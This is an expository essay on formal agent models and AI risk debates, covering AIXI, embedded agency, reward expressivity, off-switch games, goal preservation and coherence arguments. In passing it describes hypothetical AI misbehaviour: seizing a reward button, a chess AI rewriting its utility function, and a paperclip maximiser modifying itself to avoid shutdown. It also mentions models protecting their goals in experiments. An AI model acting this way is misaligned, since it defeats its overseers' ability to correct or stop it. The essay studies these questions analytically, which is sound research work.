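The usual starting point is AIXI, the theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000 and that gets the highest score on the measure of intelligence he developed with Legg. AIXI takes an action a, receives an observation o and a reward r from its environment, and repeats this until some final step m. The formula for its choice at step k, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss in *Embedded Agency*, has two parts:

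w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q for which U(q, a_1 … a_m) = o_1 r_1 … o_m r_m

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · w

The first line weights each possible course of events. U is a computer that can run any program, and the sum covers every program that would respond to AIXI's actions with exactly these observations and rewards. A program q of ℓ(q) bits counts for 2^(−ℓ(q)), so short programs count most. In the second line, AIXI adds up the rewards from now until the end and averages over what the environment might do, assuming that AIXI will also make the best choice at every later step.

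Suppose AIXI has one step left and only two programs fit everything it has seen. One is 10 bits long and the other 12, so the shorter has four times the weight of the longer, or 80 per cent of the total. The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for pressing the left button and 0 for the right. The longer one predicts 0 for the left and 3 for the right. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the left and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the right, so AIXI presses the left.

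The formula assumes unlimited computation, because AIXI has to consider every program, including those that run forever without producing output. It assumes a boundary between agent and world that only actions, observations and rewards can cross, so nothing in the environment can alter the formula. It also assumes that AIXI receives reward from outside, as part of what it perceives.

Even with unlimited computation, AIXI's choices depend on the programming language U uses, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that without further assumptions about U, AIXI is not guaranteed to succeed even in simple classes of problems. AIXI learns to predict the results of actions it takes, but generally not of actions it never tries.

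### An agent with no idea that its memory can break

*The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, presents a scenario in which AIXI drops an anvil on itself. AIXI could learn to predict what a sensor pointed at its own memory cells would show, but none of its hypotheses allows damage to those cells to change its memories or later choices. Its trainers cannot solve this by punishing the mistake, because the punishment would come after the anvil had fallen. A commenter on the dialogue reports that Hutter doesn't expect this to matter in practice, since an agent with a camera would watch itself act and form a model of itself.

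AIXI can represent one kind of death. Some of the programs it considers stop producing output, so the probabilities it gives to all possible next observations add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die, and prove that such an agent treats death exactly like a state where its reward is 0 forever.

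For an agent like AIXI, being dead counts as a reward of 0. If the agent knows its environment and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, it avoids certain death. But if we subtract 2 from every reward it can get while alive, it seeks death, because 0 is now better than any of them. Adding a constant to every outcome's utility makes no difference to an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, but here the shift changes what the agent does because the reward for being dead stays at 0.

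Martin and colleagues also proved that AIXI grows more confident of its safety the longer it survives, even in a dangerous world. It can never observe its own death, which would be decisive evidence that it was not safe. Suppose it starts out considering it equally likely that it is safe or that it has a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step. The chance of surviving 20 dangerous steps is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If it is still running after 20 steps, it will be 1 / (1 + 0.12), or about 89 per cent, confident that it was safe all along.

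### An agent that takes over the reward button

AIXI's programmers might try to control it by pressing a button to reward it when they like what it does. AIXI could get rewards by pleasing them, but it could get more by seizing the button, and Demski and Garrabrant expect it to try. AIXI aims at reward by definition, though a trained network might not.

Hiding the button in a box doesn't remove the agent's incentive to tamper with it, even if the box is clever enough to defend itself. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a more promising change, which Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011. Dewey's agent predicts the outcome of each plan and scores that prediction with its current utility function. If the function gives points for clean floors, a plan to tamper with it scores badly because the floors would stay dirty.

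But somebody still has to specify the goal function. If the agent is supposed to learn what people want and provide it, it might give them a drug that makes them want only more of the drug, because the drug is easy to supply.

### Four problems for an agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who acts on the game through a controller and needn't consider whether the game will alter the player's brain. They call an agent *embedded* if it is part of the world it reasons about, and they divide the difficulties of being embedded into four areas.

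The first is decision theory. An embedded agent may know its own program and so be able to work out what it will do. For example, a program might have to choose between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note. It searches for a proof that taking the five would get it more money than taking the ten. If it finds one, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten.

The program can still go wrong because of the statement "if I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0". If the program found a proof of this statement, it would take the five. Both halves would then be true, the second because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. So a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. Given enough time, the program therefore finds the proof and takes the five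 dollars.

The example matters because any calculation of expected utility compares what an agent does with what would happen if it did something else, and we have no good theory of what that means for an agent that can predict itself. Demski and Garrabrant do not worry that intelligent machines will make this particular mistake. An agent that sometimes acts at random gains experience of the alternatives, but that experience can mislead it. For example, a security guard who steals once on a random impulse may get away with it, but nobody would hire a guard whose policy was to steal.

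The second area is how to model a world that contains the modeller. Suppose we are mapping a road that is still being built, and the builders will look at our map and build the road somewhere else. No map we draw can be accurate. More generally, an agent cannot hold a complete model of a world that includes itself, so the truth may not be among its hypotheses. Bayesian learning then loses many of its guarantees, and the agent's confidence can swing forever between hypotheses that are all wrong.

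The third area, robust delegation, is about relying on a successor or a later self that knows more. A driver visiting a new city plans the route and trusts their later self to work out the details. It is hard to say formally when such trust is justified. An agent that trusts its later self without good reason may put a task off for ever, because it can always do it tomorrow. Omohundro's self-improving AI would face this problem each time it rewrote itself.

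The fourth area is keeping an agent's parts from working against each other. An AI that builds houses might hand the staircase to a subsystem, which could ruin the house if it optimised only for stairs. The subsystem needs some connection to the larger goal, but giving it the whole problem again would be pointless. The same difficulty arises when nobody has deliberately created a subsystem, as with Hubinger and colleagues' mesa-optimisers.

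None of these examples proves that an embedded AI would fail to pursue its goals. People manage to take the ten dollars, though we do not know how to describe their reasoning formally. But the theory is weakest when an agent reasons about itself and its successors, and the predictions that an AI will protect its goals and improve its own software are about those situations.

### Attempts to repair AIXI

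AIXI considers only environments that a computer could simulate, at least by ever better approximations, and AIXI itself is too complex to be one of them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI therefore cannot consider a world that contains a second AIXI. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute avoided this problem with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about machines that use the same device. It answers at random when any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. An agent with such an oracle can consider worlds that contain other agents like itself.

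Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this an excellent approach but note that it still assumes unlimited computation. They also examine a more direct fix, in which AIXI treats its own actions as part of the world and predicts actions and observations as one sequence. They prove that this version can fail in a very simple world, where each reward copies the previous action. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes permanently confident of that rule.

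An adversary would have to choose these actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever choose them itself. They also proved that the agent learns to predict deterministic worlds if we rescale its probabilities to add up to 1. The commonly assumed failure is therefore real but may be less serious than it sounds.

### When the world model changes

Dewey's agent scores predicted states of the world, so its utility function depends on its model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asks what happens if the agent replaces that model. Suppose programmers who know only classical physics give an agent the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model without clearly defined atoms, it can no longer use the definition to work out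 which states are good. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model.

De Blanc gives the example of an agent that models its world as a corridor of four squares. The agent assigns a utility of 1 to standing at the right-hand end and 0 to standing anywhere else, and it can detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program looks for a translation between the two models that lets each reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. The best translation it found matched the ends with the ends, and matched the new middle square with the old second and third squares at about 50 per cent each. Standing at the right-hand end therefore still has the highest utility for the agent.

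The result is less obvious if the agent's goal was to stand on the third of the four squares. The same translation then gives a utility of 1 to the new fourth square and about 0.5 to the new middle square. The method of translation produced this preference without anyone deciding that the middle square should be about half as good, and another method might have produced a different preference.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. People seem to handle such changes better, and Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because we value things like tables and chairs, which we can still recognise when physicists revise their theory of matter. But the corridor example casts doubt on the assumption that goals are separate from beliefs. Under that assumption, new information changes an agent's probabilities but not its utilities, which is impossible if the information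 changes the list of states that have utilities.

### Limits of computation

An agent with a correct model and a clear goal may still lack the time to calculate its best action. In 1955, Herbert Simon proposed that economists replace their perfectly rational agent with one "of limited knowledge and ability", as Naudé quotes him. Simon's alternative was *satisficing*, which means setting a standard and taking the first option that meets it. Someone selling a house might accept the first offer above £300,000 without estimating every offer that could still come. The seller can raise the standard if good offers arrive quickly and lower it if none arrive.

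Naudé also describes a mathematical approach in which thinking has a cost. The agent starts with a habit, p_0, that gives each action some probability. By thinking, it can move to a better set of probabilities, p, but only within a budget B:

Σ p(a) · ln( p(a) / p_0(a) ) ≤ B

If an agent's habit is to go left or right at random, a budget of 0.19 lets it choose the better direction 80 per cent of the time. So an agent that makes many mistakes may be doing the best it can with a small budget for thinking.

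In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed judging the rationality of an agent's program rather than its individual actions. They called an agent *bounded optimal* if no other program that could run on its machine would achieve higher expected utility in its environment.

A letter-sorting machine might receive one letter every second. A careful program gets 99 per cent of addresses right but takes a second and a half per letter, so a third of the letters pass unsorted and only 66 per cent end up in the right place. A quick program takes half a second and gets 90 per cent right, so it is better for this machine. On a machine twice as fast, the careful program would be better.

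To predict what a bounded optimal agent will do, we have to know its hardware as well as its goal. The best program for a slow machine may consist entirely of quick reactions and never use a utility function. Finding that program may be harder than the original task, so Russell and Subramanian also studied a weaker standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would match the best program for the original machine, however difficult the tasks become.

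### What a single number can express

Most of these agents still have one quantity to maximise. Many researchers in reinforcement learning accept Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tested this for Markov rewards, which depend on the present situation and action but not on what happened earlier.

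Their smallest counterexample has two situations and two actions, and the task is to use each action exactly once. For instance, a robot feeds a cat at breakfast and dinner. The owner wants the cat to get fish at one meal and chicken at the other, and does not mind which comes first. Let b_f and b_c be the rewards for fish and chicken at breakfast, and d_f and d_c the rewards at dinner. The two good days earn

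(b_f + d_c) + (b_c + d_f)

in total, and the two bad days, with the same food twice, earn

(b_f + d_f) + (b_c + d_c)

Both totals contain the same four numbers, so they are equal. Whatever rewards we choose, the good days cannot both be worth more than the bad days. Discounting the dinner rewards doesn't help, because it shrinks d_f and d_c by the same factor in both totals.

The robot can do the task if its description of dinnertime includes what the cat had for breakfast. The counterexample therefore shows a limit of rewards that ignore the past, not that the owner's wish is irrational. Abel and colleagues also tried random tasks in environments with a few situations and found that, in nearly every setting, some of the tasks could not be expressed. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single reward function that works in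 all of them. A designer who doesn't know where an AI will end up may therefore be unable to write a single reward function for it.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a Markov reward is enough. The agent's preferences have to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and one more. If t is a single step of experience and h is what follows it, the five axioms together guarantee that

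u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. The new axiom requires that putting the same step in front of two futures can shrink the difference between them but never reverse it. The cat's owner violates this, because fish at breakfast makes chicken the better dinner, and vice versa. Bowling and colleagues note that the original four axioms are enough if the reward can depend on the whole past, but a limited agent may be unable to remember all of it.

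Some ordinary instructions also violate the original axioms. Suppose a taxi company wants the shortest average journey that uses no more than 10 units of energy on average. Route A takes 30 minutes and 8 units, and route B takes 20 minutes and 12 units, so the company prefers A. Now suppose half of the taxi's journeys follow a third route, which takes 40 minutes and 6 units. The average is then 35 minutes and 7 units if the other half follow A, and 30 minutes and 9 units if they follow B. The company now prefers B, which violates the independence axiom. The company could replace the limit with a penalty for each unit of energy, but it would then be asking for something slightly different.

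*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a single reward cannot represent goals that the agent is unable to compare. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues more broadly, from biology, that no single utility function could replace the many mechanisms organisms use to distinguish good from bad, because these mechanisms evolved at different times and respond to different contexts. But mechanisms with separate origins can still produce consistent choices, and if they do, the theorem guarantees a utility function. The biological argument therefore gives us reason to expect inconsistent choices but doesn't prove that they occur.

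### A machine that is unsure of its objective

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes changing where a machine's objective comes from. The machine's only objective would be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. Russell and his colleagues study this as an *assistance game*, in which a person and a robot share a payoff but only the person knows what it is.

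Suppose a robot assistant could book a holiday that cannot be refunded. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the holiday is worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. If it books at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the robot switches itself off, the value is 0. If it proposes the holiday and leaves the owner able to switch it off, the owner will stop it only when the holiday is a bad idea, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot's own objective therefore gives it a reason to leave the off switch alone.

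The robot has less reason to defer to its owner if the owner makes mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, asking is worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 2, no more than booking at once. And a robot that is already certain the holiday is a good idea gains nothing by asking, even if the owner is perfectly reliable.

Russell anticipates the objection that uncertainty about an objective changes nothing, because a machine could maximise the average of the possible objectives. He replies that this works only if the machine can never learn more. In the holiday example, a robot maximising the average objective would book at once, but it does better by asking first because it can learn from the answer.

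The proposal drops the assumption that builders can write down the goal they want the robot to pursue. It also weakens the separation between goals and beliefs, since what the robot tries to do from day to day depends on what it believes about people. But the robot still maximises expected utility and has a single, fixed highest goal. The proposal also assumes that humans have a payoff function to discover. Russell acknowledges that people's preferences change, and that researchers still have to make sure a robot has no incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

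## The view that a rational agent can question its own goals

Several philosophers think that an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous could also ask whether its highest goal was worth pursuing, and might give it up. Most writers on AI risk instead expect every rational agent to treat its highest goal as Russell's robot does. The robot may change its mind about what people want, but it never asks whether satisfying those wants is worth doing.

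### Why an agent would keep its goal

The usual argument, from Omohundro and Bostrom, is that an agent judges any change of goal by the goal it has now. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips and which considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. The switch would nearly always mean fewer paperclips, so the AI rejects it.

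Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what kind of agent the argument applies to. In their example, a chess-playing AI discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that a win is worth 1, that it expects to win six of its next ten games, and that it would stop trying to win if it made the change. What it does depends on how it evaluates the future:

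- If it uses whatever utility function it will have at the time, the change is worth 10 and leaving things alone is worth 6, so it makes the change.
- If it uses its present utility function and foresees that it will stop trying, the change is worth 0, so it leaves the function alone.
- If it uses its present utility function but doesn't foresee any effect on its play, it expects six wins either way and has no reason to avoid the change.

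Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent will in effect never modify itself if it foresees the consequences of doing so and judges them by its current utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had proved only that one of such an agent's best policies is to leave its utility function alone.

### Goals that depend on beliefs

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig calls the usual argument the "finality argument". Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can work without human guidance, but for Kant, autonomy meant giving oneself the law. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues that an AI could be autonomous in Kant's sense.

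Totschnig's main objection to the finality argument is that it treats an agent's goal as separate from its understanding of the world. Totschnig doesn't rest the case on examples of people changing their goals, such as abandoning a political cause to devote themselves to their families. Defenders of the argument can reply that people are a jumble of instincts and social influences and never had a final goal.

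A rational agent has to interpret its goal. The philosopher Steve Petersen imagines a paperclip AI that is about to use up all the paper and all the people who might want to clip it. If the AI decides that the objects it makes after that wouldn't be paperclips, it will stop. Petersen suggests that a designer might avoid the question by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes. Totschnig replies that even technical terms depend on scientific theories, which may turn out to be wrong. Suppose we were told to collect as much phlogiston as possible, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. We could conclude that the task was impossible because phlogiston doesn't exist, or we could try to work out what whoever gave the instruction would have wanted if they had known about oxygen.

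This is a gap in the finality argument, because an agent cannot use its present goal to judge a new interpretation of that same goal. De Blanc's agent had this problem when it learned that its corridor had five squares, and the method of translation determined the new interpretation. But nothing guarantees that a new interpretation will be better for people. For example, an AI that decided that paperclips must have paper to clip could build a machine that clips and unclips the same two sheets forever.

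Totschnig also argues that a general intelligence would adopt only goals it considers valid, because it would understand that a goal gets its authority from some value it serves and is irrelevant without that basis. He argues that we should expect it to change its original goal whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from the agent's own will. If so, we needn't fear a paperclip maximiser, but we also can't hope to keep a superintelligent AI under our control.

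Totschnig considers this argument incontrovertible, but what the AI would understand isn't enough to establish what it would do. An atheist can know what a religion requires without feeling any motivation to obey. And if the AI does judge its goals by some deeper value, defenders of the finality argument can say that this value was its final goal all along. Häggström gave the biologist Patrik Lindenfors a similar answer, arguing that if an AI abandons paperclips for something worthier, its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

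That answer protects the argument by making it true by definition. No change in what an AI pursues would then count as a change in its final goal, so we could no longer infer that an AI that has made paperclips so far will keep making them.

### Goals and values in actual programs

The computer scientist Louise Dennis replied to Totschnig in the same journal with *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020). Dennis points out that many AI programs have no utility function to maximise. In planning systems, a goal is usually a description of a state to bring about, and the program either achieves it or doesn't. Such a program's goal might be to have *enough* paperclips. The program need not have one final goal, but programmers have no agreed method for letting it add new ones.

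Even a program that maximises utility may change its utility function by mistake, because it chooses actions using a model of the world that is bound to be imperfect. A program could also depart from pure maximisation because it has little time, avoids risk, or follows a rule that overrides any reward. Dennis thinks that such programs might sometimes change their utility functions deliberately. These possibilities weaken the finality argument as a prediction, although an agent that changes its goal by accident hasn't questioned that goal.

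Dennis also describes how programmers have given machines something like values. One group designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, which can veto a target by applying the laws of war. A later system can also make a robot consider options it had overlooked. In both cases the values only constrain how the machine pursues its goals, but Dennis sees no reason in principle why values couldn't produce new goals. An AI might have "serve humanity" as a value and "make paperclips" as a goal, and move on to another goal once people had enough paperclips.

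Totschnig might not call this AI fully autonomous, since its highest value would be fixed. Dennis doubts that the distinction matters much when the AI's behaviour is so flexible. Totschnig also expects an AI to find its own values, whereas Dennis leaves open whether people could supply them. If people could, an AI might choose its own goals and still be safe.

### Do two kinds of intelligence break the argument for existential risk?

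*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon 2021) raises a similar objection to the argument that AI could end humanity. Müller and Cannon reconstruct that argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises but think that "intelligence" means something different in each.

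Müller and Cannon argue that to escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, which covers virtually everything that people can do with their minds. The orthogonality thesis, however, is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. To become dangerous, a chess program would have to reason about things outside the game, as Omohundro's robot does. They ask why a program that can do this couldn't also question whether winning matters. In their example of a vastly improved Go program, people who worry about AI expect the program to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, but not that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon consider this distinction arbitrary.

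Häggström replies that a superintelligent program could consider both thoughts but would not have to accept both. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that belief is false. For a program that cares only about Go, "better" means "leading to more wins", so keeping a promise is better only if it leads to more wins. This reply assumes that the program's own goal is the only standard for what is better. Häggström accepts that the matter is less settled if there are objective moral truths.

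In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung considers whether a superintelligence would have to be moral. Moral realists believe that there are moral truths. According to a strong form of another view, internalism, nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. If both views are true and a superintelligence would know the moral truths, it seems that it would have to be moral. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of specialists on the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism.

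Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Internalists can accept that a professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. They would only deny that the professor is making sincere moral judgements. They would have to say the same of an AI that announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, but that would not make the AI less dangerous.

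The charge of equivocation fails because "intelligence" can mean general intelligence in both premises. The second premise then means that an AI could be better than any human at every kind of reasoning, including moral reasoning, and still have almost any final goal. Müller and Cannon object that humans reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. But this shows only that reflection can change a goal. To defeat the argument, they would have to show that reflection reliably replaces dangerous goals with harmless ones.

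The philosopher Peter Railton gives a better reason to doubt that a superintelligence would have bad goals. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, in which case a capable AI would learn both by default. Dung points out in reply that engineers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function, however pointless. But Dung treats the reward function as the system's final goal, which people who think training produces dispositions would dispute. Dung also leaves open whether every reward function could produce broad competence.

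Kutasov and colleagues had success training a model on ethical advice, which gives Railton's idea some support. But they made the advice fit Anthropic's constitution, so the result doesn't show that greater intelligence alone would have improved the model's behaviour.

### Changing a goal in order to serve it

An agent can also have a reason to change its goal without doubting it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, extend Omohundro's point that an agent might give itself a desire for revenge to deter its enemies. They argue that an agent should change its utility function if it expects the change to produce better results as judged by its current one. This will usually happen only if the agent cares how others treat it and those others can at least partly observe its utility function.

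In their main example, programmers are afraid of a paperclip maximiser and are considering switching it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe from being switched off. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, and they let it keep running. If it would make half a million paperclips with the new function and none when switched off, the change scores higher under the old function. Pretending to have changed wouldn't be enough, because the programmers care about what it will do when they can no longer stop it. The proof by Everitt and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because they assume that an agent's changes to itself do not affect how the world responds.

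Bargaining can give an agent a similar reason. Suppose two agents have to split $100 and get nothing if they don't agree. An agent that visibly hates receiving less than $80 will probably get $80, though two such agents will get nothing.

A series of such changes can be disastrous for the original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine that a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a utility function that gives equal weight to both products. They then meet a powerful AI whose goal is to have more thumbtacks and no paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt the same goal. They agree, because peace will produce enough extra thumbtacks to make up for having no paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser now aims to rid the universe of paperclips, even though each change was an improvement by the utility function it had at the time. It could have prevented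 this by making its first change on the condition that it would never make another that was worse by its original utility function.

None of this makes AI much safer. An agent would do even better by only pretending to change its goal, if it could avoid being caught, and an AI more powerful than everyone else wouldn't need to make concessions. But these cases show that the goal an agent ends up with can depend on how intelligent it is and whom it has to deal with.

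### Is it irrational to let a goal go?

Miller and colleagues assume that an agent needs a good reason to give up its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish choosing one's ends for good reasons from instrumental rationality, the only kind Omohundro and Bostrom rely on, and argue that an agent can abandon a goal without being instrumentally irrational.

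Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all day and doesn't press it. The next day she leaves the wall half finished, but she no longer wants it to be blue. According to Southan and colleagues, she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time.

In the LessWrong discussion *a timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic who used this example thinks Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants a blue wall, and she knows that she won't get one unless she keeps wanting it. Southan and colleagues reply that the wall is left unfinished only after she has stopped wanting it blue. The critic thinks this timing doesn't matter, because Marian is irrational for failing to take a necessary step towards her goal, whenever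 the bad result comes.

Whether Marian should press the button seems to depend on what exactly she wants. If she wants the wall to be blue regardless of what she wants tomorrow, she should press it. But some goals matter to us only as long as we have them. For example, someone who plans to have pudding after dinner has no reason to make sure they will still be hungry. The finality argument applies only to goals that an agent wants achieved even if it stops having them, and an agent might have final goals that aren't like this.

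In the discussion, Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and denies only that instrumental rationality requires the agent to keep it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even if we pick an agent's desires at random, instrumental rationality biases it somewhat towards choices that preserve them. Such a bias can exist even if abandoning a goal is sometimes rational.

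### What reason requires and what a machine will do

In the same discussion, Southan stresses that the argument about timing does not predict how any agent will behave. This distinction between what is rational and what an agent will do applies to the whole debate. Totschnig may be right that every goal needs a justification, but a machine that never looked for one could still make paperclips. Even if Marian is free to give up her goal, a machine that ranks its plans by how blue the wall will be next week will press the button.

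Programmers could in principle build all three versions of the chess-playing AI. The one that sets its utility to 1 for ever may be irrational, but it will still do so because of how it evaluates the future. To predict whether a system will protect its goal, we have to know how it compares possible futures, whether it can foresee the effects of a change to its goal, and whether it can influence whether the change happens. Nobody has written down how a language model compares possible futures. Some models have acted to protect their goals in experiments, but whether others will do the same depends on how developers train them, so philosophers cannot settle the question by analysing what it means to be rational.

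## Whether avoiding exploitation forces an agent to have a utility function

An argument about losing money might be a better guide to what a machine will do than an analysis of rationality. Omohundro used such an argument to predict that a self-improving AI, like any capable agent, will end up with consistent preferences however it works inside, because others can exploit an agent whose preferences are inconsistent.

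### How a money pump works

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who could have any of three contracts:

- A: a full professorship at $5,000
- B: an associate professorship at $5,500
- C: an assistant professorship at $6,000

The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank costs only $500 in salary each time. But C pays $1,000 more than A, and that is enough to make the academic prefer C to A. The academic starts with contract A. For a bribe of $20, the dean exchanges it for C. Another $20 turns C into B, and another $20 turns B back into A. The academic prefers the new contract each time, and so pays each time:

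3 × $20 = $60

The academic now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again. Ten rounds would cost $600. No utility function fits these preferences, because u(A) would have to be higher than u(B), u(B) higher than u(C), and u(C) higher than u(A).

An academic who knew that the dean would make exactly these three offers could avoid exploitation by reasoning backwards. Anyone who accepted B would go on to pay for A, so exchanging C for B means ending up with A and $60 less. The academic prefers to stop at C, having paid $20 for a better contract.

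Gustafsson therefore designed a pump that works against people who look ahead. Suppose the dean offers to end the meeting for $20, leaving the academic with A. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer to exchange A for B, and if the academic refuses again, the dean will offer C. The academic would accept that last offer, so refusing B would lead to C. The academic prefers B to C and so would accept B. This means that refusing to pay would lead to B, and the academic would rather have A, even for $20. The academic therefore pays $20 to keep a contract they could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

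### From money pumps to expected utility

Yudkowsky generalizes from examples like this in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A strategy is *dominated* if another available strategy is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. Paying to go in a circle is dominated by staying put.

An agent that trades at inconsistent prices can also choose a dominated strategy without going in a circle. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She gives 8 apples for 2 oranges, then sells one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with, because she bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them for less. This could not have happened if she had valued an orange at a fixed number of apples and traded accordingly.

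Yudkowsky extends the argument to gambles with a version of an experiment by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. Together, these preferences violate the independence axiom, because the second choice is the same as the first with a coin toss added to decide whether you get to play. The toss halves the chance of winning $1 million from 100 to 50 per cent, and the chance of winning $5 million from 90 to 45 per cent.

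Now suppose a switch is set to the certain million, and a coin toss will decide whether you play. Before the toss, you pay a penny to set the switch to the $5 million gamble. If you win the toss, you pay another penny to set it back, which leaves you two pennies worse off than if you had left the switch alone.

Yudkowsky concludes that we should by default expect a sufficiently advanced AI to look to us at least approximately as if it had probabilities and a utility function. Perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, so such an AI may still make mistakes, but people might not be able to see them. In a footnote, Yudkowsky describes the examples as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not as proofs.

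According to Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a coherence theorem would show, roughly, that if we can't see an agent's behaviour as following one consistent ordering of outcomes, the agent must be using a dominated strategy.

### What the theorems prove

People cite various theorems for the claim that an agent must have a utility function to avoid exploitation. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, checks these theorems and argues that none of them establishes the claim.

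The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about losing money. Neither is a similar theorem by Leonard Savage, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences.

*Dutch book* arguments do concern certain losses, but they restrict what an agent believes, not what it wants. Suppose you think a coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads and a 70 per cent chance of landing tails. Yudkowsky would offer you 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in return for one apple. By your reckoning, the offer is worth

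0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples

so you accept it and are certain to lose a fifth of an apple. You can avoid such losses by making your probabilities add up to 1, but your preferences could still be in a muddle.

Yudkowsky thinks the real argument for expected utility is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. According to this theorem, a policy avoids being dominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a nonzero probability. But Thornley points out that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it cannot show that agents need them.

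Some commenters on Thornley's post thought the title unfair, since these are all real theorems and have something to do with coherence. One added that nobody believes every powerful AI must satisfy the axioms perfectly, because an AI could violate them in some tiny matter that never comes up and be just as dangerous. Thornley replied that the post's target is a weaker claim, that every agent without a utility function would choose a dominated strategy in at least *some* possible situation. This claim is false if even one kind of agent has no utility function and can avoid dominated strategies in every situation. Thornley's candidate is an agent with incomplete preferences.

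### An agent that cannot compare two things

Suppose an agent can't decide between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. Thornley's test for whether it is indifferent is to add a dollar to the egg. An indifferent agent values the two exactly equally, so it would now prefer the egg. If the agent still can't decide, because a dollar seems irrelevant to the choice, it has a *preferential gap*, and its preferences are incomplete.

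Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. A utility function can represent a lack of preference only as equal value, so it would have to give B the same value as both A+ and A. But then A+ and A would have the same value, although the agent prefers A+.

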